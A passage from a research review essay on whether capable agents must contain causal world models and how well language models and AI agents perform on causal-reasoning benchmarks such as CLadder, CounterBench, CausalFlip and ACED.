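In practice an agent may do well at most goals and very badly at some. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model when an agent did well on average. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved a version of the theorem that needs only low average regret and allows agents to choose at random. The model can still be recovered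 from random choices because picking the worse bet raises regret, so low regret limits how often an agent can do it. If one bet wins 75% of the time and the other 25%, an agent that picks the worse one a tenth of the time wins 70% of the time rather than 75%.

Nayebi also proved that such a model generally doesn't determine the answers to counterfactual questions unless the result of every action is certain. Clinical trials have the same limitation, for the same reason. So even an agent that handled every goal perfectly might have no basis for saying what would have happened if it had acted differently.

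*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the 2025 theorem to agents that see only part of their environment. Nayebi points out that the goals in that proof are still fully observable. Without further assumptions, two environments with different hidden workings can look identical to an agent. The agent could then do equally well in both without learning how they differ.

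### Decisions that affect the environment

The 2024 theorem doesn't cover decisions that change the environment, which excludes most of what people usually call acting, such as driving a car. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, says this restricts the theorem to "a very limited set of decision tasks". Later work can inherit the restriction, as some theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) do.

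Richens and Everitt expected that the restriction could be removed, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version without it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. But an observer may need to know a lot beforehand. The algorithm in an earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), requires an agent with perfect policies and an observer who already knows what the decision directly affects, what else affects those things, and with what probabilities.

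One of the workshop paper's examples is an automatic sprinkler that has to keep a lawn wet without wasting water. It switches on or stays off depending on the month, which affects the chance of rain. In this small example, the observer must already know the whole graph, so the algorithm would recover only the chances of rain in different months. In larger environments, it could find causal links that the observer didn't know about.

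### Is the model really in the agent?

The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* makes two criticisms of the 2024 paper. The first is that the agent is told about each intervention directly, whereas real agents have to notice changes for themselves. Richens and Everitt reply that coping with a change is easier for an agent that is told about it, so an agent that isn't told needs at least as much knowledge. That reply is sound, but it doesn't show that many agents meet the theorem's condition. The criticism also matters less for language models, because a user can describe a change to them.

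The second criticism is that the theorem is about behaviour, while having a world model depends on what goes on inside an agent. The observer chooses the variables, has to know the agent's utility function, and does the calculations that produce the graph, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent itself uses the graph. Richens and colleagues accept a similar limit on their 2025 theorem. They say it shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

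A second doctor might have memorised the four switching points in the table and know nothing else about the diseases. An observer would recover the graph X → Y from this doctor's choices too. Within that narrow scope, the second doctor would meet Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition of understanding, but perhaps not Wilkenfeld's, as with someone who had memorised every outcome of the firing squad. An agent that coped with all the shifts in a large environment would probably have something more compact than a memorised list, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

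A doctor might also adjust every prescription correctly but, when asked why, say only that it felt right. On Hills's account, this doctor lacks part of what understanding requires. When Richens and Everitt write that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", they use "understanding" to mean only that the agent has learned a causal model.

They hope people could extract such models from capable systems and learn from them. One of their examples of competence without understanding is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program. It predicts protein shapes accurately but, according to research they cite, has not improved scientists' understanding of the underlying biochemistry. But extraction could be very slow. Part of the worst-case running time of Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm grows as *n*³*b*²ⁿ, where *n* is the number of variables and *b* is the most values any of them can take.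 For 20 yes-or-no variables, that is nearly 10¹⁶ steps.

### What this implies about existing systems

Pearl thinks human-level AI will need causal models, and the 2024 theorem supports this if human-level AI has to cope with a wide range of shifts. The theorem gives less support to the idea that people must build in a causal template, because it applies however the agent acquired its model. Richens and Everitt don't claim that any existing system copes with all the shifts in their theorem. They also point out that training can reward a system for having a causal model without giving it the information it needs to learn one.

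It would be hard to show that a system met the condition. A yes-or-no variable has four possible local interventions: leave it alone, set it to yes, set it to no, or reverse it. Ten such variables have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations of interventions, not counting mixtures of them. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model, but their theorems don't establish how much.

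A failure can be informative with far fewer tests. By the third theorem, anyone with an accurate causal model could work out a good decision after any of these shifts. So a system that decides badly after one of them either lacks part of the model or failed to use it. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could have learned a model and still do badly because of planning mistakes. The pattern of errors can help us tell which explanation is right. If a doctor prescribed in every ward as though Y caused X, that would suggest a wrong model, whereas occasional mistakes in complicated wards would look more like errors in calculation.

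Some changes are not local interventions. A new disease would add a variable to the graph, and a clinic that began to see only the sickest patients would have a biased sample. A system could have a perfect model of X and Y and still do badly when a third disease arrived.

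## How well do current models answer causal questions?

Researchers usually test causal reasoning in language models with written questions that contain all the evidence needed to answer them, so the model doesn't look anything up or run experiments. The best-known early results, from 2023, seemed to contradict each other.

Emre Kıcıman and co-authors tested language models on everyday cause and effect, and the models performed well. They expected researchers to use language models "as a proxy for human domain knowledge" when setting up causal analyses, according to *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025).

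Zhijing Jin and co-authors got much worse results with Corr2Cause, a test that lists which variables correlate and asks what causes what. For example, if A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, C can't be a cause of A, for the same reason that overheating can't cause faulty wiring in the fire chief's graph. On problems with up to six variables, models including GPT-4 did no better than guessing. Models trained on such problems failed again when the variable names or the wording changed.

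Both results can be right, because the tests measure different things. A model that has read that smoking causes cancer can answer an everyday question by recalling it, as in the causal parrots conjecture, but it can't look back to a known answer for the abstract variables in Corr2Cause, which have names like A and B. The models in both studies are now badly outdated, although the much newer GLM-5.1 also did poorly on problems like those in Corr2Cause until Roy and Parbhoo's procedure split them into steps.

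### How CLadder makes its questions

Jin and co-authors also built CLadder, which covers all three levels of Pearl's ladder. As *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes, CLadder's questions come from a program that works roughly like this:

1. It picks a causal graph, a story to go with it, and a type of question.
2. It picks the probabilities that the question needs.
3. It calculates the correct answer using the rules of causal inference.
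4. It turns the graph, the probabilities and the question into English, using templates.

Every answer is yes or no, so guessing gets about half right. The published set has 10,000 questions, and anyone can generate more, so a model can't simply have memorised them all. The test also seemed hard to cheat in other ways, since scores hardly changed when Jin and co-authors replaced the nouns with nonsense words. Even so, they concluded cautiously that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality". More than 20 later studies used CLadder data, and some drew much stronger conclusions.

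Scores have since risen substantially. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions and gave them to older and newer models. GPT-3.5 got 55.5% right and GPT-4 got 71.0%. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, got 94.7% when it reasoned step by step before answering. But Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores depend much on causal reasoning.

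### High scores without the graph

Many CLadder questions have the same form as this one, for which the story and numbers are invented:

> Age affects who takes a drug. Age and the drug both affect recovery. The probability of recovery is 40% for people who don't take the drug and 65% for people who do. Will taking the drug increase the chance of recovery?

Answering this properly requires the graph, because age is a confounder and the difference between 40% and 65% may come from who takes the drug rather than what the drug does. But in CLadder, comparing the first two numbers nearly always gives the right answer to questions like this. If the second is larger, the answer to "will it increase?" is yes and the answer to "will it decrease?" is no. The first two numbers are enough even in questions that contain as many as seven probabilities.

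A system that used this shortcut would get a question about the prayers in Murcia wrong. With the invented numbers from the first section, the chance of rain is 3 in 1,000 on a prayer day and 2.25 in 1,000 on any other day, so the system would answer that prayer increases the chance of rain. CLadder evidently has very few questions in which this comparison is misleading.

To test how well a system could do using only such patterns, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple program that combines the votes of many small decision trees. They gave it only surface features of the questions, such as the length of the text, which of the given probabilities was larger, and whether words like "increase" or "not" appeared. It answered 87% of the questions correctly without being able to read them.

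They then deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background, the causal graph or both lowered five frontier models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing some or all of the probabilities lowered scores more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance on questions that, according to Clarke and colleagues, no longer contained enough information to answer.

The models could also be very sensitive to irrelevant words. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly 100 times out of 100, but almost never once the word "hard" was missing from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question it was right only 8% of the time, and deleting any of several unimportant words brought it close to 100%. (GPT-5.2 was apparently answering without step-by-step reasoning, which raises its score on questions of this type from 75% to 99%.)

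Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data. This is plausible because the questions are widely available online, and another research group reported that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text unprompted. The patterns are also easy to learn. Four open models that had probably never seen CLadder scored between 52% and 64%. They all scored above 80% after training on 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000, even though the largest was about ten times the size of the smallest.

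### What this says about reasoning

A high score on CLadder is no longer good evidence of causal reasoning, since a program that can't read scores 87%. But this doesn't show that the models can't reason about causes.

Without the first two sentences of the drug question, which describe the causal graph, a statistician would have only two recovery rates from which to judge whether the drug helps. If she had to answer yes or no, she would probably say yes, even though she understands confounding. The models' answers to the shortened questions show that they didn't need the graph, but not whether they used it when they had it.

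Clarke and colleagues also expected scores to fall to 50% without the probabilities, but that isn't quite right because, as they point out, some CLadder questions don't depend on the numbers. In one type, which tests for collider bias, two things have a common effect but don't influence each other. The question gives a correlation between them and asks whether one affects the other. The answer is no, whatever the correlation is. These questions alone would put a perfect reasoner about 2 points above chance, and other types include some questions whose answers follow from the graph. The models could also have guessed from the story, since many of CLadder's stories have effects in a predictable direction.

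The scores for separate types of question don't fit the shortcut explanation very well either.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Average effect of an action | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 56.9% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Counterfactuals without chance | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

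The last row contains questions like the one about the firing squad, in which every effect follows with certainty. On these questions, the random forest did no better than guessing, while both OpenAI models got more than 93% right when they reasoned first. The models may have used patterns too subtle for the forest to detect, but Clarke and colleagues don't describe any that would answer these questions. Reasoning step by step also raised GPT-5.5's score on them by 24 points, as one would expect if the model was working the answers out, although extra steps could also help it apply a shortcut.

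GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model that Clarke and colleagues tested, missed nearly a third of CLadder's collider questions. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns would get them all right, and so would one that understood the graph. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore hadn't fully learned this shortcut, which is one of CLadder's simplest, and didn't reason reliably either. OpenAI has released newer models since.

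### At chance on a similar test

If models can reason about causes, they should also do well on other tests that require it. Clarke and colleagues tested several models on CounterBench, a set of 1,200 questions that Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) designed about chains of 5 to 9 events with made-up names. A typical question states that X causes V1, V1 causes V2 and so on up to Y, and asks whether Y would occur if X did not. Harder questions involve two changes at once, or one supposition nested inside another.

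Every OpenAI model that Clarke and colleagues tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is no better than guessing. Reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.5 got 50.3% with it and 51.9% without.

This is the most striking result in Clarke and colleagues' paper, but it is hard to interpret. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, and the open models they trained on CLadder scored between 59% and 72%. CLadder's patterns therefore carry over to CounterBench to some extent, and if the frontier models had learned the same patterns, they should have scored above chance too. Clarke and colleagues accept that the frontier models don't seem to rely on the features the forest used.

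The wording of the questions may be part of the problem. If X causes Y, Y can still happen without X, because something else might also cause it, just as a house can burn down without faulty wiring. To answer CounterBench's questions correctly, the reader has to assume that nothing else is involved, and Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, so the models couldn't question that assumption. A model can also score 50% by giving the same answer every time, which Chen and colleagues found that several models did on most types of question.

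Models can do much better on CounterBench with a different prompt. GPT-4o scored 52.8% when Chen and colleagues asked for answers directly, and 75.8% when they told it to extract the graph, identify the type of question and write the problem out formally. Their own method, which leads a model through Pearl's abduction, action and prediction and has it go back and check its steps, raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 68.0% to 89.9%. Both models are now outdated, but these results show that a score of 50% needn't be a model's limit. A sceptic could reply that the researchers supplied the method, and that choosing the right method is a large part of causal reasoning.

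### Pairs of questions with opposite answers

Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, tried to design a test that would penalise shortcuts. They wrote pairs of questions that mention the same events but have opposite answers. For example:

- Will an increase in umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season? (No.)
- Will the monsoon season cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams? (Yes.)

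One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set. A model that copies the answer to the most similar question it has seen will therefore get the new one wrong. Other pairs use the same wording about events that are related differently, so the answer to the first kind of question isn't always "no".

The study tested only Llama-3.2-3B, a small and outdated model. Before further training, it answered 53% to 63% of questions correctly, depending on which of three causal structures was involved. Training it on answers alone made little difference, with scores of 52% to 66%. These scores are poor, but a model that relied entirely on similar wording should have scored below 50%. When the training examples also included a line of reasoning, such as a statement that no causal path leads from umbrella sales to traffic jams, scores rose to between 69% and 89%. They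 were between 76% and 90% when the training gradually removed the reasoning from what the model had to reproduce.

Some of this gain may come from the design of the test. The line of reasoning for one question states how the events are related, and the test then asks about the same events. The model doesn't have to work out the relationship itself, but it still has to apply it to a different question, which it couldn't do by memorising answers alone. Irrelevant text before the reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points with ordinary reasoning examples and by 9 points with the gradual method. It would be more useful to know how frontier models do on the pairs without any training.

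### Open-ended what-ifs

Few counterfactual questions outside tests have a yes-or-no answer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 open-ended ones, on topics from physics to the history of empires, and asked six models to explain what would follow. One such question is what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Good answers could discuss slower growth of the mobile internet, other portable devices, or how people would have arranged to meet.

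Because there is no single correct outcome, GPT-5.4 scored each explanation in two ways. It broke the answer into claims and the causal links between them, then checked whether the text supported each link. It also graded the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as sticking to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two scores.

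| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 |

Stronger models have come out since, including from the developers of the top three.

The most common fault in answers that scored below 60 was a missing step, which affected about half of GPT-5.5's low-scoring answers and 70% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Some answers also relied on real-world facts that the question had ruled out, such as the existence of smartphones. GPT-5.5 did this in about 15% of its low-scoring answers, and the other models did it in 30% to 39%. All the models wrote better causal explanations about science and technology than about history and society.

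The first half of the score depends on whether the answer clearly expresses a link, and Wang and colleagues say that it doesn't measure whether the link holds in the real world. The scores are therefore not the share of questions that the models got right. A clear but false explanation might keep its marks, and an expert would lose marks for skipping an obvious step. The scores correlated fairly well with those of human graders (0.83, compared with 0.94 between the graders). The main results include no score for answers written by people, and historians often disagree about counterfactual history, so it isn't clear that a person would score above 64.6.

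### How people do on the same questions

Tests of causal reasoning often lack a human score to compare models against. CLadder questions require university-level statistics and a pen and paper, so it is hard to compare models with ordinary people on them. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, by Dettki, Lake and colleagues, used simpler questions that 48 New York University students had already answered for an earlier study.

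Each question describes two independent causes of one effect. In one version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The reader learns, for example, that a society has normal mobility, and estimates from 0 to 100 how likely its urbanisation is to be high. Other versions reverse some of the directions so that knowing about sociology doesn't help.

People often make two mistakes on questions like these. Suppose a house could burn down because of faulty wiring or because of arson. Before anyone knows whether there was a fire, learning that an arsonist is in town gives no reason to suspect the wiring, but people tend to think one cause makes the other more likely. Once the house has burned down, learning that an arsonist did it should make faulty wiring less likely, because the arson already accounts for the fire. This is called explaining away, and people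 don't do it enough.

The first comparison covered four language models, all now outdated. GPT-3.5 made the first mistake more than the students did, but GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not make it. The researchers also found the causal model that best fitted each set of answers. The correlation between the answers and the fitted model was 0.77 for the students, 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-3.5.

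*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) repeated the comparison with more than 20 models. Most treated the causes as independent and did much more explaining away than the students. A related analysis, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), found that 27 of 30 models showed explaining away and that 24 showed more of it than people did. For cases where the effect has occurred, both papers measure explaining away as the probability of one cause when the other is absent minus its probability when the other is present. Their figures for the students differ, at about 0.1 and 0.00, but both are small.

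These questions have no single correct answer, because they don't specify how common the causes are or how often they produce the effect. More explaining away isn't always better. If each cause is present half of the time, always produces the effect, and nothing else can produce it, the right amount is 0.5. If each cause works only 60% of the time and something unmentioned produces the effect 20% of the time, it is about 0.21. The students seem to have allowed for unmentioned causes, whereas most models treated the stated causes as nearly the only possible ones. A fire investigator who reasoned like those models would be sure of arson once she had ruled out the wiring, without considering lightning. The students' reluctance to explain away might therefore be partly reasonable, but it is harder to justify seeing a connection between causes that are described as independent.

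In the 2026 study, Dettki and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on familiar words by replacing the variable names with strings of random characters and, in some versions, adding irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed. Smaller and older models were less stable, though reasoning step by step often helped them. In a pilot study reported in *The Illusion of Causality in LLMs* (Akiba, 2026), however, one model reliably chose the right causal structure for a set of numbers when the variables had meaningful names, but often chose the wrong one when they had coded labels. Akiba's model had to infer the causes from the numbers, whereas Dettki and colleagues told the models what caused what.

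### Cases that philosophers argue about

Identifying the cause of a particular event can be hard even when all the facts are known. Suppose rifleman 2 has orders to shoot only if rifleman 1 doesn't. Rifleman 1 shoots, and the prisoner dies. Almost everyone would say rifleman 1's shot caused the death. But the simple rule that an effect wouldn't have happened without its cause gives the wrong answer here, because the prisoner would have died anyway.

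Philosophers draw such cases as neuron diagrams, in which circles stand for events and lines show which events trigger or block others. Vervoort and Nikolaev described 25 diagrams in words and asked chatbots whether the last event happened and what caused it. GPT-3.5 correctly identified the causes in only one. GPT-4 did so in 13, including one with the same structure as the riflemen case, and was partly right in two more.

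GPT-4 made one of its mistakes on a diagram in which event E happens unless F prevents it, and something else stops F from happening. It correctly worked out that F didn't happen, but then concluded that E didn't happen either, because F hadn't. It had followed most of a complicated chain of events and then got the last and easiest step backwards. It also did noticeably worse on the most complicated diagrams.

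In 2025, Vervoort and Nikolaev gave the same diagrams to three newer models, but asked for short answers that named only the earliest causes.

| Model | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 11 | 12 |

Vervoort and Nikolaev could not explain why o3-mini did so much worse than the older GPT-4, though they suspected that asking for short answers hurt its performance. All of these models are now outdated. The test is also small, and for diagrams that aren't in the philosophical literature, the correct answers partly reflect the researchers' own intuitions. Still, finding the causes takes more than applying a simple rule. No definition of "cause" that philosophers have proposed handles every case, so the researchers had to devise a new one to cover all 25 diagrams.

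### Practice on simulated worlds

If models do badly on causal questions because they lack practice, training might help. But it is hard to find enough questions with known answers, since nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) takes the answers from simulators. A language model writes a small program in which each variable depends on others, then adds variables one at a time. Changing the program and running it again shows what would follow from an intervention.

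The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on simulators whose variables had meaningless four-letter names. The model attempted each question, and they trained it further on its correct attempts, starting with two-variable simulators and working up to eight variables. An answer counted as correct only if it predicted the value of every variable, so lucky guesses were much rarer than on a yes-or-no test. The table gives the percentage of questions about interventions and counterfactuals that models answered correctly on new simulators with up to ten variables.

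| Model | Meaningless names | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.5 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7 | 60.9 |

The small model had never trained on medical simulators, so it had learned something that didn't depend on the names. It also improved on medical simulators described in ordinary English and on problems that other researchers had written. In a separate experiment, a 7-billion-weight model improved about as much from practising on simulators it wrote itself as from practising on simulators written by GPT-5. These results are better evidence of a general skill than the gains from training on CLadder, because the test questions were less like the training questions. Astorga and colleagues don't claim that the model learned to reason about causes in a way that would work however the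 problems changed.

GPT-5.5 was still ahead in both columns, but it got fewer than half of the questions with meaningless names right, even though each question included the complete causal model. Astorga and colleagues warn that the models didn't have equal computing power in this comparison, so GPT-5.5's score may understate what it could do with more time to reason. Even a person who understood the program perfectly could make a mistake when working through ten variables.

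## Can AI agents find causes by experiment?

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent needs a causal model to cope with enough changes, but they did not prove that any AI system can find the causes at work in an unfamiliar situation. Researchers test for this ability by giving a language model a simulated system to experiment on. The model selects an experiment, receives the result and then selects its next step.

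Finding causes by experiment requires more than answering a written question. A CLadder question gives the model the variables and the numbers, so the model only has to work out what follows from them. An agent repairing a failing greenhouse isn't told which settings matter, so it has to decide what to change, by how much, and when it has enough evidence. It also can't recall the answer, because the researchers invented the greenhouse. If it mistakes a correlation for a cause, its repair won't work.

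### A greenhouse with 25 controls

In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) built 540 simulated production systems, including greenhouses, hospital wards and data centres. Output has dropped in each one, and an AI agent has to find out why and recommend a fix.

In one greenhouse, the irrigation runs about 12 times a day, but the best setting is 25.6. The wrong setting stops the plants from taking up micronutrients, which kills leaf tissue and lowers the yield. The agent can measure the dead tissue but not the micronutrient uptake. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause, and three other controls reduce the yield if the dose is too high. Canopy temperature and soil moisture both correlate with yield, but only because of a hidden confounder. Correcting the irrigation raises the yield of a typical unit from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per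 week.

Each system has about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. Their names are realistic, but Chen and colleagues assigned the causal roles at random, so knowing about real greenhouses doesn't help and may mislead. This prevents a model from succeeding as a causal parrot. It also removes knowledge a grower would sensibly use, so agents may do better in real greenhouses than in these.

The agent gets 15 experiments. In each, it either records 400 units as they are or sets any combination of controls on 400 new ones. It can also write code to analyse the results. At the end it recommends a fix and gives a causal account, and a program grades the two separately.

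The program grades the fix on a true objective that the agent never observes. (In some systems, one control raises the reported output without improving anything that matters.) Let U(a) be the average value of the true objective under fix a, and a* the best fix that the researchers' own search found. The score is

B(a) = (U(a) − U(no change)) / (U(a*) − U(no change)),

with harmful fixes scoring 0. A fix passes if it scores at least 0.9, which in the greenhouse would mean a yield of roughly 1,005 grams.

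For the causal account, the agent has to name a signal that marks the hidden cause, list the misleading correlates, and say which way each control that acts on the cause affects the true objective. The account passes if its average score across these three parts is at least 0.8. If there are one such control and two misleading correlates, an agent that missed one correlate but got everything else right would score (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.83 and pass. If it missed both, it would score 0.67 and fail.

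### Which systems the agents could repair

GPT-6 Astra passed on both the fix and the account in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. The other nine models scored between 0% and 13%. These figures come from 54 of the systems, and the top three are averages of three runs. GPT-6.1 Sol's results ranged from 22% to 43% across runs on the same systems, so the gap between it and GPT-6 Astra may not be meaningful. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

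The models did better on the fix alone, and GPT-6 Astra's fixes passed in 53% of systems. The table gives the percentage of working fixes for six of the nine kinds of system.

| What makes the system difficult | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control improves only the reported output | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38 | 56 | 39 |
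| The right control works only at a middling dose | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| There are two independent causes | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 tried 60 systems of each kind. The OpenAI models tried six of each kind three times, so their 6% is one success in 18 attempts.

The last two rows look like total failure because the grading doesn't count partial success. If two causes each account for half of the loss, an agent that finds and fixes only one scores 0.5, which doesn't pass. In the subgroup systems, the agent must use something it can measure to limit the treatment to the units that benefit, and must also fix a second cause. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote exactly the right rule for the subgroup three times, but left out the other fix each time. Stopping at the first cause is still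 a serious fault. Many patients have more than one condition, and a doctor who stopped at the first diagnosis would miss the others.

### Where the investigations went wrong

The simulator can grade every experiment as if it were the final recommendation, so Chen and colleagues could see how far each investigation got. The figures are percentages of the 54 systems in each model's first run, so they differ slightly from the averages above.

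| What the agent did | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a right control by itself | 59 | 94 | 91 | 57 | 55 |
| Also tested it in the helpful direction | 44 | 89 | 87 | 54 | 49 |
| Ran a working fix | 39 | 50 | 44 | 6 | 20 |
| Recommended a working fix | 39 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 20 |
| Also explained the cause | 17 | 41 | 43 | 2 | 11 |

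The OpenAI models nearly always tested a correct control, and their failed recommendations usually lacked a second control or had the wrong dose. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed at the testing stage. In many systems it never tested a correct control by itself, or tested one only in the direction that doesn't help, which the correlations can misleadingly suggest is the better one. Most of the open models tested a correct control by itself in fewer than half of the systems.

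Agents that tested a working fix then recommended it 95% of the time, so they could usually tell when a fix had worked. GPT-6.1 Sol also recommended working fixes in at least three systems where it had never tested one. It may have predicted their effects from other experiments, or it may only have adjusted a dose that had nearly worked.

Only 55% of the fixes that worked came with a causal explanation that passed. An agent can restore the yield by raising the irrigation and still pick the wrong signal as the sign of the underlying problem. It then knows what to do about the loss but poorly understands why it happened. By Grimm's standard it still understands something, because it has seen how the yield depends on the irrigation.

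Some of the failures had little to do with causal reasoning. At each step, the agent saw only its latest result and its own notes. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the whole history instead, its pass rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%. Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate rose from 17% to 30% when it could run 30 experiments instead of 15.

### A simple program does about as well

Chen and colleagues also wrote a program that follows a fixed procedure:

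1. Record one batch of data without changing anything.
2. Rank the controls by how strongly they correlate with the output.
3. Test the top three in both directions.
4. Search for the best dose of the one or two that worked best.

This program found a working fix for 53% of the 540 systems, compared with 36.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. On the 54 systems that every model tried, it did almost as well as GPT-6 Astra. It had the advantage of keeping all its data, whereas the agents had to rely on their notes or write code to look at old results again. But the program has no general grasp of causes, so repairing half of these systems isn't good evidence that an agent has one. The program can't give a good causal account, and it never repaired a system with two independent causes or a harmed subgroup. Those systems are better tests for that reason, and the agents almost always failed them too.

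The program checks each candidate cause by intervening, so it doesn't rely on correlations alone. An agent could do the same without any insight into the system, much as people can find a blown fuse by replacing fuses one at a time.

Chen and colleagues gave the models a second set of tasks, in which the question states what the agent has to find out or decide, such as which action would detect a disorder earlier without causing more false alarms. The agent has only four turns. The ranking changed completely on these tasks. With the same software around each model, Claude Opus 5.5 got 94% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 90%, GPT-6.1 Sol 47% and GPT-6 Astra 41%.

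One explanation is that deciding what to investigate is a different ability from answering a question someone has already posed. That fits Gemini 3.1 Pro, which hardly ever repaired a system. It fits the two OpenAI models less well, because both scored 77% with different software that let them write code. Their low scores without that software probably reflect the software they were given and the short limit on turns as much as their reasoning.

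Neither set of tasks has a human baseline, so we don't know whether an experienced engineer would beat 43%, particularly with controls whose names don't indicate what they do. People took part only by labelling 48 steps from the agents' investigations, to check an automatic labeller.

### Good predictions from a wrong graph

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions agents made with the causal graphs they had inferred. The agent studies an imaginary crystal whose properties, such as temperature and radiation, affect one another and its resonance frequency. It then has to predict the frequency of a second crystal that follows the same equations. The agent's graph receives an F1 score, which combines the share of true arrows the agent found with the share of its arrows that were true, and is 1 for a perfect graph.

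With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its graphs had an F1 of only 0.47. When it could also intervene, its accuracy was 80% and its F1 rose to 0.80. The result without experiments is close to Pearl's complaint about curve fitting. The agent has access to all the second crystal's other properties, so a formula fitted to past records is enough to predict the frequency. The prediction doesn't require working out how the other properties affect one another, and past records may not contain enough information to do so.

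Choosing the experiments also seemed to matter. Yang and colleagues gave a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, the results of well-chosen interventions instead of letting it run its own. On four-variable problems its accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse. The supplied experiments probably weren't the ones it would have run, so this doesn't show that the act of choosing helped.

Many failures came from stopping too soon. Agents used only about half of the experiments they were allowed, and those that failed often submitted equations that contradicted data they had already collected. Having the agent check its hypothesis against that data before answering raised accuracy on the four-variable problems from 48% to 60%.

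Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, found that agents also keep bad hypotheses on NewtonBench, a test that asks them to discover laws in 12 areas of physics. The laws differ from the real ones, so an agent that recites Newton gets the wrong answer. Gravity might weaken with the cube of the distance, for example. In about a quarter of the failures of a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway. It misread or invented results even more often. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that agents on NewtonBench already know which variables matter, which makes the test less demanding than ACED in that respect.

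*BoxingGym* (2025) tests explanations more directly. After experimenting in one of ten simulated environments, an agent has to explain what it found to a second agent that hasn't seen the experiments. This resembles Krenn and colleagues' condition that a machine with understanding can pass it on, except that the student is another machine. Larger models generally did better, but some environments were too hard for all the models tested, which are now outdated.

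### Do agents learn from their results?

An agent could also do well by relying on what it already knew and ignoring its experiments. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested for this using real data from human cells in which scientists had switched off one gene at a time. In each of five rounds, the agent picked 128 genes, trying to find those that strongly affected a trait such as how much of an immune-signalling protein the cells made. After each round, the researchers showed it either the true results or the same results shuffled among the genes.

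Shuffling the results made little difference. On one data set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 such genes with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. On another, the averages were 78.8 and 79.4. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models were choosing genes from prior knowledge. This is strong evidence against the view that these agents were doing science, but the models are now old.

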